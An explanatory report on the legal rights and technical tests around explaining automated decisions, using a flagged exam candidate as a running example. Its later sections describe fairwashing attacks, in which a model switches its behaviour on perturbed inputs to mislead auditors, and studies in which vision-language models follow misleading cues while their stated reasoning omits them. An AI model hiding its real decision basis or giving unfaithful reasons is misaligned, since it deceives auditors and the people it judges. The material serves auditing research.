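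In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million over automated deactivations of drivers between 2018 and 2022. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers and that Uber will appeal. The authority objected that Uber had not properly informed drivers or provided adequate human review. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites two GDPR articles as the legal basis, Article 22 and Article 13, which sets out the duty to inform people.

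These cases are evidence that people can challenge a decision without a technical explanation of the model, but weaker evidence that the challenge will help them in time. The fine came at least four years after the conduct it punished, and a fine does not by itself restore a driver's account.

Metikoš and Ausloos derive a demanding test for human review from the Uber rulings and similar cases. As Mike summarises it, the reviewer must be able to understand the output, hear the affected person and reach a different conclusion. An invigilator who sees only a score and a "confirm" button would fail at least the first two requirements.

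### A right to an accurate explanation

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, fears that the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* will calm people without helping them. He argues that because the Court excluded formulas and other technical material that a layperson couldn't understand, the organisation selects and writes the explanation itself, and outsiders can hardly verify it. He also expects companies to cause delays by invoking trade secrets, since the authorities and courts that must weigh these against individuals' rights are already overburdened. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, shares the concern about this balancing and argues that trade secrets should justify refusing an explanation only in exceptional cases.

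Metikoš sums up the GDPR as providing "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". This goes too far as a reading of the ruling, because an inaccurate account would not describe the procedure "actually applied". His criticism is more convincing as a point about proof. If the university told the candidate that her gaze had triggered the flag, she would have no way to check whether that was true, even though she is entitled to a true explanation. He hopes that courts will interpret Article 86 more ambitiously, for instance by requiring interpretable models in some cases and giving outside critics more access.

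Article 86 of the AI Act, however, entitles people to an explanation but, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, not to human intervention or a new decision. Mike describes Sarra's argument that this could leave people worse off when a deployer follows the Act's rules on human oversight. Genuine oversight means the decision is no longer fully automated, so the person loses the stronger GDPR safeguards and keeps only the explanation.

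### Complaints under Article 85

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes linking that explanation to a remedy. BEUC, an association of more than 40 consumer organisations, wants official guidelines on Article 86 to set out two steps. The affected person would first ask the deployer for an explanation. If the answer suggested a breach of the AI Act, she would complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act.

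For this to work, the explanation would have to cover more than the reasons for the decision. BEUC wants it to help people recognise whether the deployer failed to tell them about the system, whether human oversight was ineffective, and whether the system used biased data or lacked proper validation. The candidate's letter might therefore have to state whether anyone had tested the camera with medical devices. The explanation would then include the evidence that Ghassemi and colleagues value.

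BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that believes it owes no explanation should have to say why within a short, fixed period. The university, for example, might refuse to give the candidate an explanation because its invigilator, not the camera, made the decision. If it had to state that reason, she could at least dispute it.

BEUC campaigns for consumers, and its proposals aren't law. They also don't solve a practical problem with complaints under Article 85. The authority that receives a complaint takes it into account when supervising the market, but the article doesn't require the authority to restore anyone's exam result. The candidate's complaint could help get a defective camera withdrawn, and she could still lose her place on the course.

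### What the exam candidate needs

She needs five things from the university to get her own paper marked. Each has a possible legal basis, but not always a secure one.

| What she needs | What she can do with it | Possible basis |
|---|---|---|
| The footage | Show what she was holding and for how long | Right of access under Article 15 GDPR |
| The alleged act | Deny it or justify it | Article 86, as a main element of the decision |
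| The rule applied | Argue that it permits her meter | Article 86 and the exam regulations |
| The human reviewer's reasons | Find a mistaken assumption or a missing check | Article 86, as part of the decision-making procedure |
| A route to review | Have the decision reversed | Article 22 GDPR in some cases, otherwise the university's appeal procedure or national law |

The footage should include the minute or so around the flagged frame, because a single picture might not show her pricking her finger before she looked at the screen. The university may have to blur other candidates, and it must not delete the recording while she can still appeal. She may not get everything she asks for, because access to evidence before a trial is conditional and often subject to strict procedural requirements (*Non-discrimination law, the GDPR, the AI act*, 2025).

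The university should name the specific act it alleges, such as "using a phone at 10.42", and quote the rule that prohibits it. If the rule bans "communication devices", a meter that can't send messages doesn't break it, even without a permit. If the rule bans all electronic devices, her defence depends on her permit.

Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, offers a useful model for the reviewer's reasons in its advice on notices to deactivated workers. It wants the notices to identify the teams that reviewed the decision, the job titles and relative seniority of the people involved, and how long each team took. In a campaign launched in 2025, it also called for the contact details of a human and instructions for requesting a review. Likewise, the candidate should learn whether the invigilator looked at the footage, whether he knew about her permit, and whether he had noticed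 anything before the camera flagged her.

The form of the review matters too. Wachter and colleagues describe several, including having a human make a fresh decision and rerunning the algorithm after someone has checked the input. Rerunning the algorithm makes sense for a credit score based on a wrong income, because the bank can correct the figure. But the candidate's frame contains no error to correct, so an unchanged camera would give it 0.91 again. She needs someone who was not involved in the original decision, will look at the meter and has the authority to restore her paper.

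With all five, she could probably win in a few minutes without anyone explaining the model. She would have a much harder time if the footage were too blurred to show what she was holding. The university's case would then depend on the score, and she would need evidence of whether the camera can distinguish a phone from a meter in pictures of that quality. If the university couldn't provide any, it should not treat the score as proof that she had a phone.

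## Whether the explanations report what the model did

If a university relies on the exam camera's score, it has to explain that score truthfully, because the CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an account of the procedure the organisation actually applied. The network's weights determine the score, but a person can't read from them why one frame scored 0.91, so researchers test the faithfulness of explanations indirectly. They change the image and measure how the score changes, change the model and check whether the explanation changes too, or test the explanation on a case where they planted the cause.

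### Deleting and inserting pixels

The most common test removes pixels in the order in which a heatmap ranks them. If the map is right about which pixels mattered, the score should fall quickly. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) gives the formula, here in simplified notation:

Deletion(k) = F(x with its k most important pixels set to x₀)

*F* is the model's score and *x₀* is a neutral value such as black. The tester plots the score against the share of the picture removed and measures the area under the curve. A smaller area is better. The insertion test instead starts with a blank picture and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

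Suppose the candidate's frame has four regions: her hand, her face, the desk and the wall. One heatmap ranks them in that order and another ranks them in reverse.

| Regions removed | Score, hand removed first | Score, hand removed last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area under the curve | 0.35 | 0.72 |

The first map scores clearly higher. The test doesn't depend on human opinion about which parts of the image the model should have used, so if the model relied on a reflection on the desk, a map highlighting that reflection would also score well.

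### Images unlike any in the training data

Covering the candidate's hand with a black square hides the meter, but it also adds something that never appeared in the camera's training pictures. The camera's score may then fall because the meter is gone or because the square disrupts the features the camera computes. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) made this objection to deletion tests. Models are generally built on the assumption that new pictures will resemble the training pictures, and deletion breaks that assumption.

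The effect can be large enough to hide the difference between a good map and no map. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven explanation methods on a model that classifies breast MRI scans, and compared them with removing patches in random order. They removed patches either by painting them black or by attention masking, which leaves them out of the calculation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for some of the methods.

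| Order of removal | Painted black | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |

With black patches, HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, did no better than chance, and the best methods did only slightly better. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat the random order. The model and the heatmaps were the same in both tests. The model classified only 57 per cent of the test scans correctly, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to better models, but the problem with black patches probably does. Attention masking works only in transformers, which process a picture as separate patches. A provider whose camera uses a convolutional network would need another way to hide parts of the image.

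*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* proposed a test called Remove and Retrain (ROAR). The tester removes the top-ranked pixels from all the pictures, trains a new network on the damaged pictures and measures how far its accuracy falls. Because the new network is trained on pictures with gaps, the fall isn't caused by the gaps being unfamiliar. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random by this measure.

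ROAR takes a lot of computation, since its inventors repeated the retraining five times for every method and every level of removal. It can also miss important pixels when the picture contains the same information twice. If the meter's screen and casing are each enough to identify the device, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the results depend partly on the structure of the data, regardless of the explanation's quality. A more basic problem for the candidate is that ROAR tests newly trained networks, not the one that flagged her.

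Some measures are so weak that a worthless heatmap can pass. Average Drop multiplies the picture by the heatmap and checks how much of the model's score remains. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels. On 1,000 photographs, it scored about as well as real heatmaps, because it only dims the picture and a network can still recognise the contents. It did not score well on ROAD, a measure that blends removed pixels into their surroundings and compares removing the most important pixels first with removing the least important first. A map that doesn't rank pixels in a meaningful order gains nothing from that comparison.

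The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) finds that the faithfulness tests ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion often rank the same explanation methods differently. A provider that quotes one faithfulness score for its heatmaps should therefore state how it replaced the removed pixels and what a random heatmap scored on the same test.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model rather than the images. They replaced its trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A map that depends on what the model learned should change as the weights are replaced. In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about the objects, so its maps should differ from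 those of a properly trained one.

Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which sharpens a Grad-CAM map by multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map. Plain gradients and plain Grad-CAM passed both tests.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the model's top layers. The signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the outline of a bird stayed visible in the absolute values. The outline remained because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline. With a black baseline, random gradients of +1 or −1 give ±0.9 for a bright pixel of 0.9 and ±0.1 for a dark pixel of 0.1, so the absolute values are the original pixel values. A map that clearly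 outlines an exam candidate's hand may therefore be showing the invigilator the content of the photograph rather than what the model used.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the test's outcome depends on the images used. It used images with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined each network's answer, and its maps differed from those of a random network. Its failure in the original test therefore does not prove that the method never responds to the model. The exam camera's provider should run the test on frames that contain a phone, a pen and a water bottle, so that the maps have more than one conspicuous object to highlight.

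Passing is only a minimum. A map can change completely when someone wrecks the model and still be wrong about the intact one.

### Planting a known cause

To test whether a heatmap is right, researchers need an image in which the cause of the model's decision is known. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted small coloured shapes onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trained networks to name the shapes. The backgrounds were equally common for every shape, so they gave no clue to the answer. Because the networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy, they must have used the shapes, and a faithful map should highlight nothing else. Of the measures of map quality compared, the widely used Average Drop agreed least with the maps' true quality.

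Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, added a translucent watermark to photographs of cats and dogs as a clue that a network should not use. In one training set the watermark was a useful clue, appearing on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. It appeared on half of each in a second set and on none in a third. The network trained on the first set learned the shortcut. It scored 0.92 on similar pictures and 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

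The heatmaps failed to distinguish this network from the others. All five methods that Clark and colleagues tested, including integrated gradients and two forms of LRP, highlighted the watermark whenever it was in the picture. The marked area received about twice the average attribution, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the picture explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in attribution, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue or noise in training explained 2 to 3 per cent. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no information from any model, gave similar maps.

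Reversing the colour code, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels low ones, left the pictures and the networks' accuracy essentially unchanged. But some methods, including one form of LRP, now assigned less attribution to the watermarked area. Their attributions apparently depended largely on the size of the input numbers.

This weakens one of the best arguments for heatmaps, that they expose shortcuts. In a 2019 case, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, and the researchers found that the watermark was more common on horses. Results from Clark and colleagues, who used LRP with the same settings, suggest that it would have highlighted the watermark whether or not it was more common on horses, and that the 2019 discovery depended on checking the training data.

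The experiment is limited because Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the attributions, the part that responded best to the model in Adebayo and colleagues' tests. They also didn't test Grad-CAM, which revealed the shortcut in the doctor and nurse pictures. But the candidate's meter has a lit screen against a dark desk, so an integrated gradients or LRP map might well highlight it whatever the camera had learned.

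### The chest X-ray benchmark

Medical images allow another check, because radiologists can mark where a disease is. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists outline ten findings, including collapsed lungs, on a set of X-rays. Other radiologists independently outlined the same findings to show how well experts agree. The researchers then used the first group's outlines as the reference for judging both the second group's outlines and the heatmaps from seven methods.

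They used two measures, overlap and hit rate. Overlap is the area that two outlines share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. If each outline covers 100 squares and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33. The hit rate is the fraction of X-rays on which the heatmap's brightest point lies inside the radiologists' outline.

Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but in the preprint's figures its overlap was on average 27 per cent worse than the human benchmark and its hit rate 29 per cent worse. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or occurred in several places. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76 per cent worse. Its overlap was better than the radiologists' for two findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), where it was 56 per cent better.

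The model recognised support devices, a category that covers tubes and other equipment, almost perfectly, with a score of 0.969 on the scale where 0.5 is chance. Yet the brightest point of the heatmap lay on the device in only 36 per cent of cases. If Grad-CAM misses devices this often when the model is detecting them, a heatmap for "collapsed lung" that leaves the chest drain uncoloured is weak evidence that the drain did not influence the prediction.

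However, the benchmark measures agreement with radiologists, not faithfulness. As *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains, the evidence a model uses need not lie inside the annotated region, so if a model relies on the surroundings, even a faithful map will score badly. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model or the heatmap was at fault. The distinction hardly matters to a doctor who hopes the bright area shows where the disease is, but a developer needs to know which it was, because a faithful map that highlights an area outside the lung would have revealed a defect in the model.

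### Methods that disagree

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* summarises a study by Krishna and others in which three widely used methods, LIME, KernelSHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values) and integrated gradients, often gave contradictory explanations on four real datasets. It also describes medical research by Arun and others, who found that heatmaps reproduced poorly across different network designs.

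Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the credit differently and both be correct by their own definitions, so disagreement between methods doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong. A university makes an error when it presents either number as the single correct measure of how important the candidate's hand was.

Explanations of different networks can also disagree when each is faithful to its own network. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features vary together. Suppose phones and lit screens nearly always occur together, so that two cameras are equally accurate even though one relies more on the phone's shape and the other on the light. A faithful ranking puts shape first for one camera and light first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can therefore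 be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked relative to each other, which makes it incomplete.

The university judged the candidate with a single camera, so she can give up stability and insist on a faithful ranking for that camera. A regulator who wants to know what exam cameras of this type generally respond to can't give up stability, and would do better to treat shape and light as a group.

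### Manipulated explanations

Bordt and colleagues showed that a provider can pick the most convenient of several honest explanations. A provider can also produce a false one. Poolpol and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others and by Dombrowski and others showing that changes too small to see can alter a picture's heatmap. Someone who wanted the heatmap to highlight the candidate's hand could, in principle, make such changes to the frame before computing it. Storing the original frame, with a digital fingerprint made at the time of the exam, would let an expert recompute the heatmap from the unaltered picture.

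Another attack changes the model. SHAP and LIME work by feeding a model many altered inputs, which often look unlike real data. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) simulates an attack by Slack and others that exploits this. The attacker's model uses a protected characteristic to decide real cases but switches to a harmless "foil" feature when it receives the altered inputs, so the explanations attribute its discriminatory decisions to the foil alone. A camera system could do the same by treating frames with greyed-out regions differently from ordinary ones.

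Researchers call this fairwashing. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that it remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model. A simulation in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* is more encouraging. In it, a measure called AXE always scored the correct explanation better than the false ones. The simulation used tabular data, though, and heatmaps may be harder to check. For the exam camera, an auditor's best defence is to use pictures the model can't distinguish from real frames, such as staged photographs of candidates with and without headscarves, because the dishonest model would then have no signal to switch its behaviour.

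### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and co-authors, proves that a large class of attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing when someone uses them to infer how a model behaves. The result applies even to methods that work exactly as designed.

The proof assumes that the method is complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the score and a reference score. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of simpler models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. The proof also assumes that the type of model is moderately flexible, so that its behavior can change near one input without changing much elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

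An example with a single input shows the idea. Let *x* be the brightness of the object in the candidate's hand, from 0 to 1. The baseline is *x* = 0, and her frame has *x* = 0.8. Camera A's score is 0.75 times the brightness. Camera B's score rises to 0.90 at *x* = 0.6, then falls by 0.15 for every further 0.1 increase in *x*.

| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at x = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score at x = 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
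| Attribution for brightness | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score at x = 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.45 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.60 in both cases, because brightness is the only input and must account for the whole change. But a slightly brighter screen would raise A's score and lower B's. Since the attribution is the same for both cameras, anyone who infers the direction from it will be right half the time on average, which is no better than chance. Always answering "rise" is right for A and wrong for B, and answering "rise" 70 per cent of the time is right 70 per cent of the time for A and 30 per cent for B.

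With many inputs, one can build a model that sums a separate function of each input. Because the method is linear, it handles each function separately, so the same construction works for every pixel.

The theorem shows that SHAP can mislead people, but it doesn't prove that SHAP does so about any particular camera, and a trained network may be much smoother than camera B. But a reader can't tell from the attributions alone which kind of camera she has. The explanation cards of Günther and colleagues supply the missing information by measuring how the prediction varies among similar cases. The theorem also shows a limit of the perfect faithfulness rating that Sovrano and colleagues gave to exact Shapley values. These values account for the whole score, but the candidate can't use them to predict what would have happened with a dimmer screen.

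Attributions still have several uses. In a linear model, an attribution is the weight times the distance from the baseline, so it shows the effect of a change. The last step of the exam camera's concept bottleneck is linear until the total is converted to a score, so the 2.28 points for "phone in hand" can be used to predict reliably what correcting that concept would do. Gradients are not complete, but they are accurate for very small changes. In the example, they are 0.75 for camera A and −1.5 for camera B, which distinguishes the two cameras.

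Of the remaining methods, repeated querying is the most useful. To learn how a dimmer screen would affect the decision, a person can dim the screen in the picture and run the model again. This takes one run per question, and the answer doesn't depend on a theory of attribution. Heatmaps can still help people choose which questions to ask.

### Concept scores that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model shows how it calculates a decision from its concept scores, but those scores can also contain information that the concept names don't describe, a problem called leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that had to recognise men in pictures and encoded the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

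Suppose the exam camera's model was trained on 200 frames that all show a candidate holding a phone. Invigilators sat at the back of the hall and annulled 80 of the 100 papers there, but only 20 of the 100 at the front. The model can predict annulments more accurately by using the row, but it has no concept for the row. It can instead encode the row in its score for "phone in hand", giving 0.95 at the back and 0.75 at the front. Both scores correctly indicate a phone, so a test of concept accuracy would not detect this.

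Suppose two candidates with phones behave identically, each with 0.30 for "gaze away" and 0.02 for "second person", and the weights are the same as before.

| | Back row | Front row |
|---|---|---|
| Phone in hand, weight 2.4 | 0.95 → 2.28 | 0.75 → 1.80 |
| Gaze away, weight 1.2 | 0.30 → 0.36 | 0.30 → 0.36 |
| Second person, weight 3.0 | 0.02 → 0.06 | 0.02 → 0.06 |
| Constant | −0.87 | −0.87 |
| Total | 1.83 | 1.35 |
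| Score | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The threshold is 0.80, so the camera flags only the candidate at the back. The explanation for flagging her gives "phone in hand" as the main reason, but the candidate who was not flagged also has a phone in hand.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another:

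I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

*C* is the true concept, *Ĉ* the model's score for it and *Y* the outcome. The true concept is "phone" in all 200 frames, so it provides no information about which papers the invigilators annulled, and I(C; Y) is 0. The row can be identified from the model's score, which reduces the uncertainty about the outcome from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. I(Ĉ; Y) is therefore 0.28 bits, all of which is leakage.

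Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 would prevent this particular leak, since both candidates would then have a total of 2.40 − 0.87 = 1.53 and a score of 0.82. But an uncertain 0.55 would also become a 1 and count fully against the candidate. And rounding can't help if the hidden information is strong enough to change a concept from 0 to 1. Another remedy is to train the concept scores without reference to the outcome and the final layer on the true concept labels, as Koh and colleagues did in one version of their model. Training then doesn't reward the network for encoding the row, though a score may still vary with it by accident.

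*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a bottleneck that models how concepts depend on one another, and tests it by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures. After shuffling, the labels contain no information about the picture or the outcome, so a model that still predicts well must get its information elsewhere. The new model showed no sign of leakage. Label-Free CBM, which takes its concepts from a language model, leaked strongly because its final layer predicted the class from the exact values of the concept scores.

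Leakage is easier to define than to measure on real pictures. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, detected the expected trends in artificial data, but the stability of their measure depended on the classifier they used to estimate the information. A low reading can also be misleading. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* points out that leakage doesn't reduce a model's accuracy, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal it.

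*Measuring What Matters* tested four designs trained on automatically discovered concepts. An ordinary bottleneck had a leakage score of 0.052 and a design called ProbCBM scored 0.108, while ECBM scored only 0.002. But ECBM predicts the outcome from the image instead of from its concepts, so there was little reason for hidden information to pass through them. Its explanations could have almost no leakage and still be irrelevant to its prediction. A provider should therefore report both the leakage and how far the camera's score moves when someone deliberately reverses a concept.

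*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that leakage isn't always a fault. A list of concepts is rarely complete, and forcing a model to use nothing else can reduce its accuracy considerably. Accepting leakage may be reasonable for a model that sorts photographs of birds. In the exam hall, however, leaked information counts against a candidate without being named, so she can't dispute it. The provider should therefore add the missing concept or accept the lower accuracy.

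### Wrong names for real features

Even a score without leakage can have the wrong name, especially if software chose the name. In Ferrando and colleagues' experiments, for example, a language model wrongly labelled background features as animals, although the network's values for those features were real.

New pictures can expose a misnamed feature by separating the named thing from what usually appears with it. For "phone in hand", the provider could photograph phones lying on desks, empty hands in the same position, and hands holding wallets. If the feature averaged 0.9 for hands with wallets and 0.2 for phones on desks, "object in hand" would be a better name.

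Concept relevance propagation has an additional weakness because it builds on LRP. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, LRP highlighted watermarks regardless of their role. Clark and colleagues didn't test the concept version, so its maps need the same check before a provider relies on them to show where a feature responded.

### Stated reasons that omit the cause

A rationale generator that receives only the picture and the classifier's label fails Adebayo and colleagues' test, because it will write the same sentence for every classifier that gives that label, including one with random weights. Such a generator can be faithful only by luck. Translators that work from the classifier's features can pass the test, though their explanations may still be wrong.

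Models that decide and explain in one text need a different test. The tester adds a misleading cue, such as a hint in the question, and compares the model's answers with and without it. If the cue changes the answer but the model's reasoning doesn't mention it, the stated reasons are incomplete. Turpin and others (2023) and Chen and others (2025) found such omissions in language models, but both studies tested older models on text.

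*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) extended the test to models that accept images. The reasoning text mentioned biases much more often in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, than in other models. Inconsistent reasoning was sometimes a warning sign of bias even when the text never mentioned the bias.

In November 2026, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues published a more detailed experiment in *Beyond What They Say*. They asked Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, for the colour of a polygon and kept 50 scenes that it answered correctly. Then, without changing the polygon, they marked each picture in a way that suggested a wrong answer. In another version, they also added a written hint suggesting the same answer.

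| Misleading cue | Chose the endorsed wrong answer | Did so without mentioning any cue |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the picture | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Marks and a written hint | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

In the first row, the model usually reported the wrong colour as if it had seen it. In the second, most of its explanations mentioned a cue, which makes them look more honest, but its answers were worse. Of the 49 explanations that accompanied wrong answers, 41 left out the marks on the picture: 35 mentioned only the written hint and six mentioned neither. Rahimiakbar and colleagues note that the model may not have recognised the marks for what they were, in which case it couldn't have reported them.

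Asking the model to be more open didn't solve the problem. When the researchers told it to cite visual evidence and mention any cues, unmentioned errors on 40 scenes fell from six to none, but the model still got 39 of the scenes wrong. On photographs with recoloured objects, errors rose from 83 to 95 per cent with the same request.

Other models behaved differently. Qwen3.5 followed the marks in only eight of 48 polygon scenes and in none of 45 photographs. When the written hint was added, it followed the cues in half of the polygon scenes but mentioned a cue every time. All four models in the main experiment were small and can be downloaded by anyone, so the results don't show how a leading commercial model would behave. They do show that a model can mention a cue and still follow it, so the mention isn't proof that the cue had no effect.

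In the exam hall, the classifier's red box could easily be such a cue. Suppose the university shows a vision-language model the candidate's frame with the box around her hand and asks whether she is cheating. The model might answer "yes, she is holding a phone" because of the box, but not mention the box. To test this, the university could submit the same frames with the box, without it, and with a box around a candidate's empty hand. If the answer depended on the box, the vision-language model would be restating the classifier's output.

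Another test is to edit the written reasons and check whether the answer changes. Rahimiakbar and colleagues found that replacing a misled explanation with a sound one can correct the answer. But a sound explanation usually contains the right answer, and supplying the answer alone sometimes helped even more. To show that the reasoning mattered, a university would also have to compare the effect of a sound explanation with that of the answer alone.

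### Typical failures and how to detect them

All the tests in the table require access to the model, so the provider or an auditor has to run them. Any edits to the candidate's own frame have to start from the stored original.

| Explanation | Typical failure | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients or LRP heatmap | Bright or sharp-edged objects light up whatever the model learned | Randomise the weights and compare signed maps; plant a mark that has no bearing on the answer |
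| Grad-CAM heatmap | The colour misses small objects or merges several features | Edit one object at a time and rerun the model |
| Shapley values over regions | The result depends on how the software fills missing regions, and a dishonest model can exploit the filling | Repeat with several fillings; query the model with realistic pictures |
| Any complete and linear attribution | The number doesn't reveal what a change would do | Make the change and rerun the model |
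| Concept bottleneck | A score carries unnamed information, or the decision bypasses the concepts | Shuffle the concept labels and retrain; deliberately reverse a concept |
| Automatically named feature | The name describes something that merely accompanies the real trigger | Use new pictures that show the named thing and its usual companions separately |
| Rationale generator | The sentence fits the label but not the classifier's evidence | Swap in another classifier that gives the same label and see whether the text stays the same |
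| Translator of features | The nearest available word is too specific or wrong | Replace the named object with similar ones and compare the scores |
| Self-explaining model | The reasons omit a cue that changed the answer | Add and remove the cue, then compare both the answers and the reasons |

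## Whether people judge and challenge decisions better with explanations

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness without making an invigilator better at recognising false alarms. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give them to people and measure what those people do. These experiments can measure four effects.

Trust is a person's belief that the system is right, which researchers usually measure with a rating scale. Understanding is the ability to say what a model responded to, or to predict what it will do with a new picture. Accuracy is the share of decisions that a person gets right with the system's help. A challenge succeeds when it reverses a wrong decision. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. An invigilator who reads that the camera detected a phone may understand the flag better and trust it more, then confirm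 it without looking at the desk. His accuracy would not improve, and a wrongly flagged candidate would still lose her paper.

Much of the evidence on images comes from medicine, where researchers can compare people's decisions with a known diagnosis.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

Jabbour and others tested whether heatmaps protect clinicians from a model with a systematic fault. Their 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0 per cent of the time. They then saw an ordinary model's predictions for three patients and a deliberately biased model's predictions for three others. Some participants, chosen at random, also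 saw heatmaps.

The ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them, but this 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant. The true effect of adding heatmaps to the biased model could plausibly range from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so they may have helped a little. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

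The bias was visible in the heatmaps, which highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. But the clinicians saw only three predictions from the biased model, and they were trying to diagnose a patient rather than find faults in the model.

Heatmaps also added little in an experiment with specialists. In this study, described in the systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with its prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well. The prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding the heatmap raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. The study was one of only eight in the review (15.7 per cent)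 rated as having a low risk of bias.

### Following wrong advice

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring the advice when it is right. An explanation that makes people more willing to follow advice reduces under-reliance but increases over-reliance.

Prinster and others measured both in an experiment that *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) also discusses. They asked 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read eight chest X-rays each. The physicians had to open each X-ray before seeing the AI's suggestion, which was correct for six of the eight. One group saw boxes around the areas that supposedly supported the suggestion, and the other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, much like a prototype network's explanation.

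| Physicians' accuracy | Boxes on the X-ray | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the AI was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The group shown boxes did significantly better when the AI was right. When it was wrong, both groups did badly, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. For the two patients with a collapsed lung, 297 of 313 diagnoses were right when the AI correctly reported the condition, but only 26 of 115 were right when it suggested pneumonia instead.

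Physicians also accepted both right and wrong suggestions faster when the suggestions came with boxes. No group saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed to the errors. Radiologists prepared the explanations by hand to imitate a good AI system, and a real system's explanations might be less convincing.

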